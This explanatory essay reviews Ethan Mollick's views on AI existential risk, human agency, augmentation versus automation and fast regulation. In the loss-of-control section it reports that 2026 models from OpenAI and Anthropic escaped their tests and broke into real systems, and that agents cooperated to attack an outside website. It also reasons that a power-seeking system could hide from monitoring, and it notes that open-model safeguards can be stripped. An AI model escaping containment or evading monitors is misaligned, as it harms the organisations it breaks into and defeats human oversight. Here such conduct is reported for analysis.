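# Ethan Mollick on AI risk, existential risk and human agency

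## Who is Ethan Mollick, and how likely does he think an AI catastrophe is?

Ethan Mollick is a professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, where he studies how artificial intelligence affects work and education and helps direct the Generative AI Labs. He has a PhD and an MBA from MIT's Sloan School and a bachelor's degree from Harvard, according to Masters of Scale's *The future of work & education with AI*. Outside the university, people know him mostly as a writer. His newsletter, One Useful Thing, had 175,000 subscribers when TIME interviewed him for its list of the 100 most influential people in AI (*Ethan Mollick*, 2024). He published *Co-Intelligence*, about working with chatbots, in early 2024, and its successor, *Co-Existence*, on 20 October 2026.

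He has unusual access to AI labs for an academic. In a radio interview for WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?*, which aired on 25 July 2025, he said that he talks "to all the AI labs on a regular basis" and, while recommending some AI tools, that "I don't take any money from any labs". That statement covers only the labs. He has also co-founded a startup and advises others, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, and he sells books about using AI. His field is management and innovation, not the technical work of keeping AI under control, and he mostly talks about the probability of doom as an outsider.

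Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm that humanity as a whole survives, so a disaster that killed a tenth of all people would be catastrophic but not existential. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that experts generally worry that people will either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it.

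Arguments about losing control of AI usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. They also depend on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Mollick more often describes AI as a general-purpose technology, one that affects most of the economy in good and bad ways, as electricity did. He and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly.

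### The four futures

*Co-Intelligence* describes four possible futures. In the first, "as good as it gets", progress stops and AI remains the useful but clunky tool of 2024. In "slow growth", it keeps improving at a pace that people and institutions can follow. In "exponential growth", its abilities keep doubling. In the last, "the machine God", developers reach AGI and then superintelligence, perhaps through recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same), and humans are no longer the most capable minds.

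In 2024, Mollick thought the most likely futures were the two between the extremes of stagnation and an existential threat. Wink (2024), in *Living and working with AI*, quotes the passage where Mollick calls these two "more likely" and describes a world "where AI is ubiquitous, but very much in human control". Knowledge at Wharton gives the same ranking, with both extremes as unlikely.

This list is odd because the first three futures differ in how fast AI improves, while the fourth is an end point. If abilities keep doubling for long enough, exponential growth leads to the machine God, unless growth slows first. Mollick also attaches human control to the exponential future, but this is an extra assumption that fast growth doesn't guarantee.

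This matters more now than in 2024 because, by Mollick's account, the exponential future is the one that happened. "We are living in an exponential", he wrote in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), citing a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how much human work an AI can do from one prompt with at least a 50% chance of success. He puts the figure at four minutes in 2024 and 17 hours in April 2026, and counts eight doublings over the life of the measure. After that, METR's tasks became too easy to measure AI ability accurately.

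In the same post he writes that handing work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, brings new risks "as we lose control over what, exactly, the AI is doing". He means an ordinary loss of control, like that of a manager who no longer knows how a report was put together, not extinction. Still, the remark fits poorly with "very much in human control". The website for *Co-Existence* places the book in "a time before true AGI", which puts the present somewhere between his third future and his fourth. He doesn't say there or in the post whether the fourth has become more likely.

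### What he has said about doom, by date

In *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick asked readers to worry less about "one giant AI Apocalypse" and more about "many small catastrophes". He made the same case that year in a TIME essay, *We're Focusing on the Wrong Kind of AI Apocalypse*. He mentions the fears of mass unemployment and of AI growing beyond human control, and grants that "discussing these concerns seems important" before he turns to misinformation and deepfakes.

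The strongest sceptical statement from 2024, that an existential threat "is unlikely", is a Knowledge at Wharton writer's wording, not Mollick's. It comes straight after a passage on a different subject, in which Mollick thinks the probability of computers becoming sentient is small, though "enough serious people worried about it" for him to include it among his four scenarios. Only the phrase about serious people is quoted from him. Sentience and danger are separate questions, since an AI could kill people without feeling anything, and a sentient one could be harmless. Perhaps Mollick said both things to the webinar audience and the writer compressed them, but the article doesn't show whether he did. Penn Today's *Five questions for Ethan Mollick* is also a paraphrase, consisting of one line about a Politico interview in which he reportedly explained why AI's "apocalyptic" capabilities are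 overrated. That line concerns what AI can do, not how probable a disaster is.

Mollick himself was milder in September 2024. He told TIME that whether humanity will perish or achieve transcendence is "an important question", but that he was more interested in AI's short- and medium-term effects on education and work.

On 25 July 2025 the WBUR host asked him how well political leaders understood AI. He answered that nobody knows exactly what will happen, then complained that many discussions end up with "a focus on existential risk, which I think is very real". This could mean either that the risk is very real, which is how people quote it, or that the concern is sincerely held. His next sentence is about the "very serious people" who are worried. He then mentioned the people who dismiss all this and expect AI to cure every disease, and said "I don't know who's right", so he concluded that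 the danger was "worth spending some time worrying about". Earlier in the programme he had called himself "cautiously optimistic".

His latest statement comes from an Axios interview of 2 November, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). In September 2026, researchers at the AI developer Anthropic had said publicly that AI could kill everyone. When Mills asked about such warnings, Mollick replied, "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse." Axios edited the conversation, and an ellipsis follows that sentence, so a qualification may have been cut. The published answer continues with a "but" and his complaint that existential risk is taking up all the attention.

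Mollick's wording has changed from "seems important" to "obviously", but his estimate of the risk, if he has one, most likely stayed roughly where it was. "Unlikely", "very real" and "obviously we should worry" aren't probabilities, and all three could describe one person who has believed since 2024 that the chance is about 3%. He also still makes a concession about doom and then turns to nearer matters. Watching the exponential future arrive may have raised his estimate of the machine God, as it would have for many people in his position, but he hasn't said so.

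He has given no p(doom) in any of these statements, and nobody asked him for one in the published interviews with TIME, WBUR and Axios. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Anthropic's Evan Hubinger at over 10% for human extinction within a decade, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Elon Musk at up to 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25%. These estimates don't share a deadline, and probably not a definition, so they shouldn't be averaged, but they are easier to dispute than the phrase "very real".

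### The forecasts behind 2% and 12%

*Co-Intelligence* reportedly gives other people's estimates of the risk. An unofficial summary of the book by expanding.mind lists a 2–12% probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, which it labels "expert consensus". The numbers match the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

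The tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They made individual forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them. The institute gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for the long-range questions the institute also asked participants to predict each other's answers and scored them on how close they came. Rose Hadshar and the institute published the median answers on AI.

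| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills over 10% of humans within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups were almost a factor of six apart on the first question, so "consensus" is the wrong word for their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of paid argument. The 12% is also not the experts' p(doom), because it is their forecast for a catastrophe that most of humanity would survive. The 3% in the second row is closer, although it leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

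The figures are still useful for testing what "I don't know who's right" commits someone to. Take a world population of 8 billion. The event in the first row kills at least a tenth of it, or 800 million people. Multiplying by each group's rounded probability gives:

- superforecasters: 0.02 × 800 million = 16 million expected deaths
- AI experts: 0.12 × 800 million = 96 million expected deaths

An expected toll is a way to compare an unlikely huge harm with a likely smaller one. It is not a prediction, since the catastrophe doesn't happen in most of these futures. Both totals are minimums, because the question covers any death toll above a tenth of humanity. The second row gives higher totals, since 0.38% of 8 billion is about 30 million and 3% is 240 million.

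Someone who can't tell which group to believe and gives them even odds would put the probability of the catastrophe at about 7%, with an expected toll of 56 million deaths. If they trust the superforecasters nine times as much, they still get 3% and 24 million. Mollick described slightly different camps on WBUR, the worried and the dismissive. If people who put the risk at exactly zero take the superforecasters' place, even odds between zero and 12% come to 6%, or 48 million expected deaths. The expected toll is small only for someone fairly confident that the worried side is wrong, and Mollick says he isn't confident either way.

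The sum depends on the probabilities, and there are good reasons to distrust them. Only 30 people answered the expert version of the first question. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI extinction is common. The most damaging comment was that in a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. A cut of that size would reduce 16 million expected deaths to 16. An institute employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less suggestible than the public, which seems right, but how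 much less was an open question.

However, the forecasters made their predictions just before ChatGPT came out, and they badly underestimated the AI progress that followed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The excerpt from *Co-Existence* that Mollick published as *The Next Phase of AI* (2026) opens with a group of top forecasters who faced the same question in 2022, apparently in this tournament.

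The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and views on long-range risk, so the experts' better forecasts of progress are little reason to prefer their higher estimates of doom. A better argument for higher estimates comes from a survey after the tournament. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Someone who thinks AI is improving exponentially, as Mollick does, should probably start from these conditional figures.

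### Does he treat an unknown risk as a small one?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that a situation is so uncertain that nobody can predict anything about it, and therefore it will be fine. The conclusion doesn't follow. His post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* was about the economist Tyler Cowen, not Mollick. In an essay that the Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that existential risk from AI is "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and that society should take the plunge.

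Alexander asks his readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and that uncertainty wouldn't be reassuring. He then tries to defend Cowen's argument in several ways, but finds that each fails. One defense is that no major invention has ever killed humanity. Alexander answers that more intelligent species have replaced their predecessors every time, so the base rate could be roughly 0% or roughly 100%, depending on the comparison. Another defense treats extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes and gives it a 1% chance. This fails because anyone can change the number of outcomes by describing them in more or less detail. He adds that a lack of proof doesn't make the chance zero. His own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is 33%.

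Alexander is a bit unfair to Cowen. "It'll be fine" is Alexander's phrase, and he mostly doesn't answer Cowen's separate point that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future that works, so people who argue about it for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism. Alexander's rule that total uncertainty about a statement means 50% is also shaky, because the answer depends on which statement you start from. He made the same objection to counting outcomes. Still, "we needn't worry" doesn't follow from "we can't know".

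Mollick said on WBUR that he doesn't know who is right, so the question deserves some worry. Judging by his own words, he doesn't commit the safe uncertainty fallacy, and critics who group him with Cowen on this point are mistaken.

He does come close to a similar error in *Co-Intelligence*, where he gives as part of his reason for not focusing on superintelligence that the middle futures are "more likely". How much attention a future should get depends on more than its likelihood. As the sums above show, a 3% chance of losing everyone can outweigh a near-certainty of something much smaller. His other reason, that people have choices to make in the middle futures, doesn't depend on which futures are more likely.

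Alexander's complaint about vagueness also applies to Mollick. Alexander asked whether Cowen's "distant possibility" meant 1% or 33%, and Mollick's "very real" is just as vague. Without even a rough range, readers can't tell whether "some time worrying" means a few hours or a large part of a government's AI budget. The tournament's participants had to be more specific. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction this century below 1%, but they still gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity.

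## Why does he put human choices at the centre?

Mollick avoids focusing on AI doom mainly because he thinks that focus obscures decisions ordinary people can make now. He made this case most fully in his 2024 TIME essay and has repeated it since, although AI has changed a lot.

### The argument in steps

The essay's argument goes roughly like this:

1. When people talk mostly about an apocalypse, AI becomes "a thing we either build or don't build". Only "a few dozen Silicon Valley executives and top government officials" have a say in that, so the talk "robs most of us of our agency".
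2. Existing AI will change work and education even if developers never improve it.
3. Many people decide how to use it, including managers, workers and teachers.
4. If they wait, someone else makes the choice for them. The result is "many small catastrophes": bosses use AI for layoffs and surveillance, and teachers use it in ways that leave some students behind.

The second step has held up best. In 2024 Mollick supported it with a study of time savings, GPT-4's test scores, and the fact that Microsoft and Google were putting AI into their office software. He added that AI mostly affects educated, well-paid and creative workers, who had never really faced automation before. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic also predicts major changes even if AI stays at its present level, though the company thinks such a stall is unlikely.

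The first step is weaker. A few dozen people decide whether to build more powerful AI because they run the labs and governments, and talking about something else doesn't give anyone else a say in that decision. The other steps don't depend on the first, though, because a manager who is terrified of extinction still has to decide what her team does with AI.

A bigger limitation is that her decision about a school's homework policy has almost no effect on whether a lab builds a system that nobody can control. *Co-Intelligence* has the same limitation. Wink quotes Mollick as writing that "in those worlds we get to make choices about what AI means", but "those worlds" are the two middle futures, in which he assumes that humans stay in control. His argument is about how to use AI that people control, and it gives no reason to expect that they'll keep controlling it.

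Mollick gave a more practical version in his 2024 newsletter post *Confronting Impossible Futures*. He observed that organisations plan for recessions and elections but rarely for better AI. He partly blamed the talk of superintelligence ("Who can plan for a machine god?"), because people who must either plan for that or not plan at all will not plan. He recommended scenario planning, in which an organisation works out how its strategy would change in each of his four futures.

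In the same post, he draws on his first academic paper, which was about Moore's Law, the pattern in which the density of computer chips doubles about every two years. He found that chipmakers had turned the prediction into a target and kept finding new ways to hit it. He expects the pursuit of AGI to work similarly and keep AI improving even if AGI is out of reach. This is in some tension with the TIME essay, because it makes the ambitions of a few companies a main cause of the changes that everyone else has to manage.

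On WBUR in 2025 he gave examples of choices about AI that show why agency, in his sense, takes effort. Companies quickly discover that AI can write performance reviews, but a review that no human has thought about may be worthless. He would ask whether a human needs to be involved and, if not, whether the task needs doing at all. He writes his own first drafts because he thinks by writing, then has AI criticise them. He also said that students who use AI to get answers think they have learned but haven't, while those who use it as a tutor can learn a lot.

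### More work or fewer people?

The time-saving figure in the TIME essay comes from what Mollick calls an early controlled study from September 2023. People using AI saved more than 30% of their time and did better work. The models in that study are long obsolete, but the number is a good example.

Suppose ten people do 100 tasks a week, and AI cuts the time for each task by 30%. The same ten people can now do about 143 tasks a week (100 / 0.7), or seven people can do the original 100 and the company can fire the other three. The AI is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which one happens.

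Mollick wants companies to keep all ten workers. He argues that companies that do more with the same staff can dominate those that do the same work with fewer people. He also argues that workers who feel safe will share what they learn about AI instead of hiding their use of it out of fear.

The arithmetic supports him more than one might expect. Ten salaries for 143 tasks cost the same per task as seven salaries for 100, so a company that keeps everyone has no disadvantage in labour costs, provided that it can sell the extra work. But not every company can do this at once. If ten such companies share a market and employ 100 people between them, they can all keep their staff fully occupied only if customers buy 43% more. If customers want only 10% more, the work takes 100 × 1.1 × 0.7 = 77 people. The other 23 then have to find different work, or everyone has to work shorter hours, even if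 the managers want to avoid both.

Larger savings make this harder:

| AI cuts the time per task by | Ten people can do | Or the old amount takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.43 times as much | 7 people |
| 50% | 2 times as much | 5 people |
| 90% | 10 times as much | 1 person |

By late 2026 some teams had apparently reached the last row. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) writes that executives keep telling him about teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive. A company that got the same gain everywhere would need at least ten times as much work to keep all its staff busy. It would have to invent new things to do, which is much harder than selling 43% more. So far the gains have stayed in those small teams, and Mollick reports infighting instead of a company-wide boom.

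There is little evidence on what firms have chosen. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) cites OECD figures that 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025, but these figures count any adoption, whether the firm augments its workers or replaces them. Block, a financial services company, announced in February 2026 that it would lay off 40% of its staff and implied that AI was the reason. Mollick thinks the company probably used AI as an excuse.

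Anthropic is a better-documented case, though an AI developer is not a typical employer. As of May 2026, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Some of this is work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a human four years. Anthropic has therefore automated most of its code writing and also augmented its engineers, so a firm in this position could honestly say it is doing either.

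Developers also make choices before AI reaches any manager. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that developers could aim much more of their research at helping workers, but that economic incentives and the culture of computer science push them towards replacing workers. They agree with Mollick that automation isn't inevitable. However, if they're right about the incentives, a manager who wants to augment her staff will often have to choose among tools that developers designed to replace them.

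### From chatbots to conjurers

A change in the technology tested Mollick's argument. In 2024, chatbots acted only when a person asked for something, but by 2026 people were giving AI agents hours of work at a time. In *The Shape of the Thing*, from March 2026, Mollick describes a three-person team at StrongDM, a security software company, with two rules that forbid humans to write code or review it. People write the plans and look at the finished product, while agents do everything in between, at a cost of at least $1,000 per engineer per day.

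In the same post he accepts that recursive self-improvement is "an explicit item on the roadmap of every major AI company". He cites Dario Amodei, who explained at Davos how models that are good at coding and research can help build their successors, and OpenAI, which said its latest coding model had been instrumental in creating itself. He doesn't know how far this will go and mentions that labs could run short of computing power or data.

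Mollick argues that "uncertainty is not the same as helplessness". Schools, companies and governments have no established rules for using AI, so each organisation that finds a good way to use it sets a precedent for the rest. He warns that the window to shape AI "may not last long".

This is a good argument for acting early, but it covers only some of the choices. A hospital can set a precedent for other hospitals, but it can't do much about how a lab uses AI to build the next AI. If the loop closes, the same few dozen people as in the first step of the TIME essay will probably make the most important decisions, and the short window is a reason to pay more attention to those people.

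Over the following months, he scaled back some of his claims about the role people would play. In August, after AI agents in OpenAI's security tests worked together to break into an outside website, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Agency and Agents* that agency would increasingly decide what happens next with AI, and asked, "But whose agency?" He had expected that people would have to organise the work of groups of agents, as managers organise a company. In October, Mollick (2026) admitted in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had been wrong, since "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do".

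*Co-Intelligence* described two ways of working with AI. A centaur does some parts of the work and gives others to the AI, while a cyborg passes the work back and forth with it. On 20 October 2026 Mollick added the conjurer, who summons agents, gives them a task and evaluates what comes back. The first two ways keep a person in the loop, he writes, but "you can only be in so many loops at once". He calls the conjurer's way "the most powerful way to use AI" and admits that it loosens control over how the AI gets its results.

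In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) shows how much control a person can give up by handing a project to an AI. He describes asking one to make a trailer for his new book and getting back an animated film 45 minutes later. It was more ominous than he would have liked, "but that was the AI's decision, not mine". He still chose the project, knew the book well enough to see what was off, and asked for another version.

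The sociologist and blogger Carrigan complains in *The declining potential for agency with LLMs* (2026) that each new generation of models "minimises the potential role for human agency". Carrigan quotes Mollick on a map that required "judgement calls about hundreds of little choices", which the AI made without him. This seems right about how the work gets done, but people can still decide whether to hand it over. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, Mollick treats that decision as the new question, asking when to refuse AI's help and when to "hand over the keys entirely". Arnold uses Mollick's categories to make this decision in *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers in practice* (2026). Arnold lets AI digest the week's circulars but would never let it do the first reading of interview-style research data, because a researcher has to know the data.

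A conjurer's control then depends on judging the results well, which may get harder the longer they use AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automated systems wears down the critical thinking people need to oversee them, and that the makers of AI agents give users few tools for checking the work. This is a position paper based on earlier research, so it doesn't show how fast a typical conjurer loses the skill. If they're broadly right, someone who freely chooses to delegate work this year could be less able to take it back in five years.

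### Can managers afford to choose?

Competition is an obvious problem for this emphasis on human choices. A manager may prefer to use AI to augment her staff, then find that a rival who replaced workers with it charges lower prices. Mills raised a similar problem with Mollick in the Axios interview of November 2026, asking whether society can steer AI when the chief executives adopting it are under pressure to deliver profits.

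He replied that he talks to chief executives all the time and "they don't know what to do with this technology". He said most of them know that "pure automation is not what they want either", because firing everyone and replacing them with AI is "not how you build competitive advantage". He added that jobs tend to evolve and that not everything is happening immediately.

This answer is about what executives want, but Mills had asked about pressure. Executives who seek out a professor known for recommending augmentation are also more likely than most to favour it. His point about competitive advantage is better. If every company can buy the same AI, a company needs something else to gain an advantage, such as staff who know its customers. But this works only while the staff add something that the AI can't, and Mollick's own posts describe the range of such things shrinking. He seems to see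 that executives' good intentions aren't enough, because in the same interview he called for a policy response to encourage augmentation.

The problem is worse if, as in his description of the conjurer, the most powerful way to use AI is also the one with the least control. Companies that compete on results will then tend to drift towards less control, even if nobody wants that outcome.

### Gradual disempowerment

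Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this worry from companies to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. That would be an existential catastrophe even if every AI system did what its users asked.

They start with why economies and governments serve people at all. Part of the reason is that people deliberately control them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. The rest is that these systems need people. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials who carry out policy, and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler who treats these people badly enough eventually runs into trouble.

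AI removes the need for people step by step. Companies that insist on close human oversight become slower and more expensive than their competitors, so they loosen it or lose business. As wages make up less of the economy, people have less money to influence what it produces. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care about its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people.

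Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the government to protect people from the economy can shift the problem to the state. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

Each decision to hand work to an AI can be sensible. A purchasing manager lets an AI choose suppliers because it gets better prices. A bank lets one approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes, and a ministry has one draft regulations because its officials are overworked. None of these people decided that humans should stop running the economy. Mollick and Kulveit and colleagues both start from the observation that many people in many organisations will decide what AI does to society. Mollick takes this to mean that power is spread widely, but Kulveit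 and colleagues conclude that perhaps nobody can stop the process.

Their argument is about incentives, and parts of it are open to doubt. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but have plenty of political influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and under governments that still need human officials and police. That's a fair reply, but it means people might lose political power long after they lose their jobs, which would give voters time to react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Mollick can't rely much on that criticism, because he thinks AI is improving exponentially.

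He has a partial answer. Companies that use AI to augment workers still need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need is a large part of what keeps the economy serving people. His preference for augmentation therefore addresses the right problem, even though he argues for it as a way to get better jobs and better companies. If people asked his question about whether a human needs to be involved, they would also catch some bad handovers early. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, and they list cultural norms that support human agency among the possible remedies.

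Mollick can't solve the problem of everyone else's choices by appealing to individual ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a limit the more money it costs them, and countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. A company can keep a person in charge of its own purchasing, but it can't make its competitors do the same. When Mollick told Axios that "we get to make choices on how this technology works", the "we" had to mean something larger than a company, with the power to bind all the competitors at once.

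## How does he want AI to be regulated?

That larger "we" would most obviously be a government, or several acting together. Mollick wants governments to watch AI closely and act quickly when it does harm. He has described this approach briefly, in interviews, without saying which agency would do the work or what powers it would need.

### What he has asked for

In his 2024 webinar about *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick called for "fast regulations". He said that "as harms emerge, we need to take action against those harms", but he didn't want to block good uses, since "some of the bad uses are baked in". He wanted "regulators watching very closely and reacting", and thought that "we're not there yet". Knowledge at Wharton also reports, in paraphrase, his worry that too much preemptive regulation could stifle experimentation.

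Penn Today's one-line summary of his Politico interview mentions "the need for government to set clear regulatory guidelines". Guidelines usually tell companies what to do before something goes wrong, so he may have been asking for some rules that bind developers before any harm occurs. But the wording is the university's, and it's too short to confirm that he meant this.

In July 2025, Mollick told WBUR that the right approach in politics is "probably a fast reaction to change", with "fast responses by experts to emerging problems", because nobody can anticipate all the risks. He had only "spent a little time with" the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had come out that week, but he liked that it assigned experts to assess and solve problems. He called the part about testing AI, explaining its decisions and improving control over it "very admirable". He was less sure how fast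 a government that was "rapidly changing and downsizing" would carry out the plan, and who would do it.

In November 2026 he told Mills that AI's effect on jobs calls for "a policy response" that encourages augmentation instead of automation. He didn't name a policy. A tax break, for example, would have to define augmentation, which is hard when a company can augment and automate at the same time, as Anthropic does.

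This request also differs from fast regulation because the government would act before most of the harm occurs. That's reasonable, since Mollick can see this harm coming, but the same reasoning applies to any harm people can foresee, including loss of control. Nobody can anticipate every risk, which is a good reason not to try to write all the rules in advance but a poor reason to write none. Mollick's wording allows for this, as he objected to pre-writing "all of the potential risks".

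### Is AI like electricity?

Mollick mainly compares regulating AI to regulating electricity. He said on WBUR that governments don't necessarily regulate electricity when someone first generates it, but "you absolutely regulate how it's used". This approach suits a general-purpose technology. When Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, nobody could have written sensible rules for microwave ovens. One AI model can write a wedding speech or a phishing email, so a rule against phishing makes more sense than a rule about writing.

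However, electrical safety now depends heavily on advance rules. Builders have to install circuit breakers before anyone moves in. People learned these rules from earlier fires, and the first national electrical code in the US appeared in 1897, fifteen years after Edison's station opened. This history supports reacting first and then turning the lessons into advance rules, but it also shows how long that can take.

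Governments also regulate some electricity generation in advance. A nuclear plant needs a licence before it starts up, while a rooftop solar panel faces much lighter rules. Both produce the same electricity, but a nuclear accident could be far worse. By the same reasoning, whether a government should regulate an AI system before its release depends on the worst harm the system could do.

### What fast regulation needs

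For fast regulation to work, four things have to happen in order:

1. A harm occurs, small enough for society to recover from it.
2. Someone detects it and reports it.
3. Regulators understand what caused it.
4. A rule takes effect before the damage is beyond repair.

Detecting AI's harms gets less attention than reacting to them quickly. Esmer and Ozel's November 2026 op-ed, *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, argues for a standardised and independently verified system to track these harms. They have a point, since regulators can't react quickly to harms that nobody has counted.

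Speed still matters when a harm is growing. Suppose a new kind of fraud starts by costing people $10 million a month and doubles every three months until a rule stops it completely. If the rule takes a year, victims lose $450 million (30 + 60 + 120 + 240). If it takes six months, they lose $90 million, which is 80% less. These numbers are invented, but for any harm that grows exponentially until a rule stops it, halving the delay prevents more than half the losses.

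AI also changes while regulators work. By the METR measure that Mollick cites, the amount of human work an AI could do from one prompt grew about 255-fold between 2024 and April 2026. A legislature that spent those two years writing a rule would have designed it for much weaker AI. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes this point about government in general, arguing that the gap between AI and the ability to govern it "is not static; it compounds".

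### Voice-cloning fraud

Mollick demonstrated this problem on WBUR by cloning his own voice from 30 seconds of him talking about cheese, recorded on a laptop microphone. The host said the copy was close but wouldn't have entirely convinced her. Mollick thought it was probably good enough to get past most of the voice checks banks use for logins.

Fast regulation works fairly well here. Victims usually notice their money is gone, although some are too embarrassed to report it. Investigators understand fraud, and banks can refund customers. Regulators can also move quickly. In January 2024, a robocall with a cloned voice of Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later, on 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission announced that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices.

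The Commission acted so quickly partly because it could apply a general law that Congress had passed in 1991, long before anyone could clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio.

A new rule won't deter scammers who are already breaking the law, so regulators would do better to target banks that accept a voice as a password and companies that sell voice-cloning tools without checking for consent. Mollick's own advice, which people can act on sooner than either measure, is for families to agree on a password so they can check whether a caller asking for bail money is really a relative.

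### An open model without its safeguards

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download a copy and retrain it. Mollick said in 2024 that people can strip the controls from powerful open models "with just a little bit of work".

Detection is much harder here than with voice cloning. A company that runs a closed model can notice suspicious requests and shut the account, but nobody is watching when a criminal runs an open model on their own computer. The target of a phishing email usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether one did. Even if regulators identify the model, they can only make websites delete it and stop the developer from publishing the next one, because they can't recall the copies people already have.

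How much this matters depends on what the model can do. If it only writes better spam, people can improve their filters, and regulators can learn from one release before the next. If it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the first misuse might kill thousands of people, and copies of the model would still exist. Regulators' last good opportunity to act is then before release, for example by requiring the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed.

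Such a rule could keep useful models from researchers and small companies, and it wouldn't bind developers in other countries. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in summer 2026, supporters of open-weight models published an open letter on the models' importance. Mollick's warning about good uses applies more here than in the other two cases, but it supports limiting the rule to the most capable models, not waiting until someone misuses one.

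### Loss of control

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their tests and got into real computer systems without permission, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. The companies disclosed the incidents within about a week of each other, and both paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and safeguards. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026), whose fiancé works at Anthropic, writes that Anthropic's models had compromised at least three organisations and that the company hired METR to investigate.

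The government was slower. On 10 September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. By early December, Congress still hadn't passed a law on such incidents. But the damage was limited, so regulators had time to learn from it, and in this sense fast regulation can handle harms like the escapes.

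The approach fails if an escape is serious enough that people can't recover from it. A system able to take power from people could probably hide from their monitoring, so they might not detect the problem in time. Even if they did, they might no longer be able to enforce a rule. Faster regulators would help only before people lose control.

Mollick could reply that small escapes will come before large ones, as they did in 2026, and that regulators can react to the small ones. This is plausible but not guaranteed. But a rule that follows a small escape and prevents a large one is still a rule made in advance of the large one. Fast regulation can therefore deal with some of this risk if regulators treat a near miss as a harm and act on it before anyone is hurt. Mollick thinks the danger is worth worrying about, so he has good reason to want regulators to do at least that.

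### What the law already requires

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI. Almost 150 of them became law. Three state laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced models combine fast regulation with advance rules.

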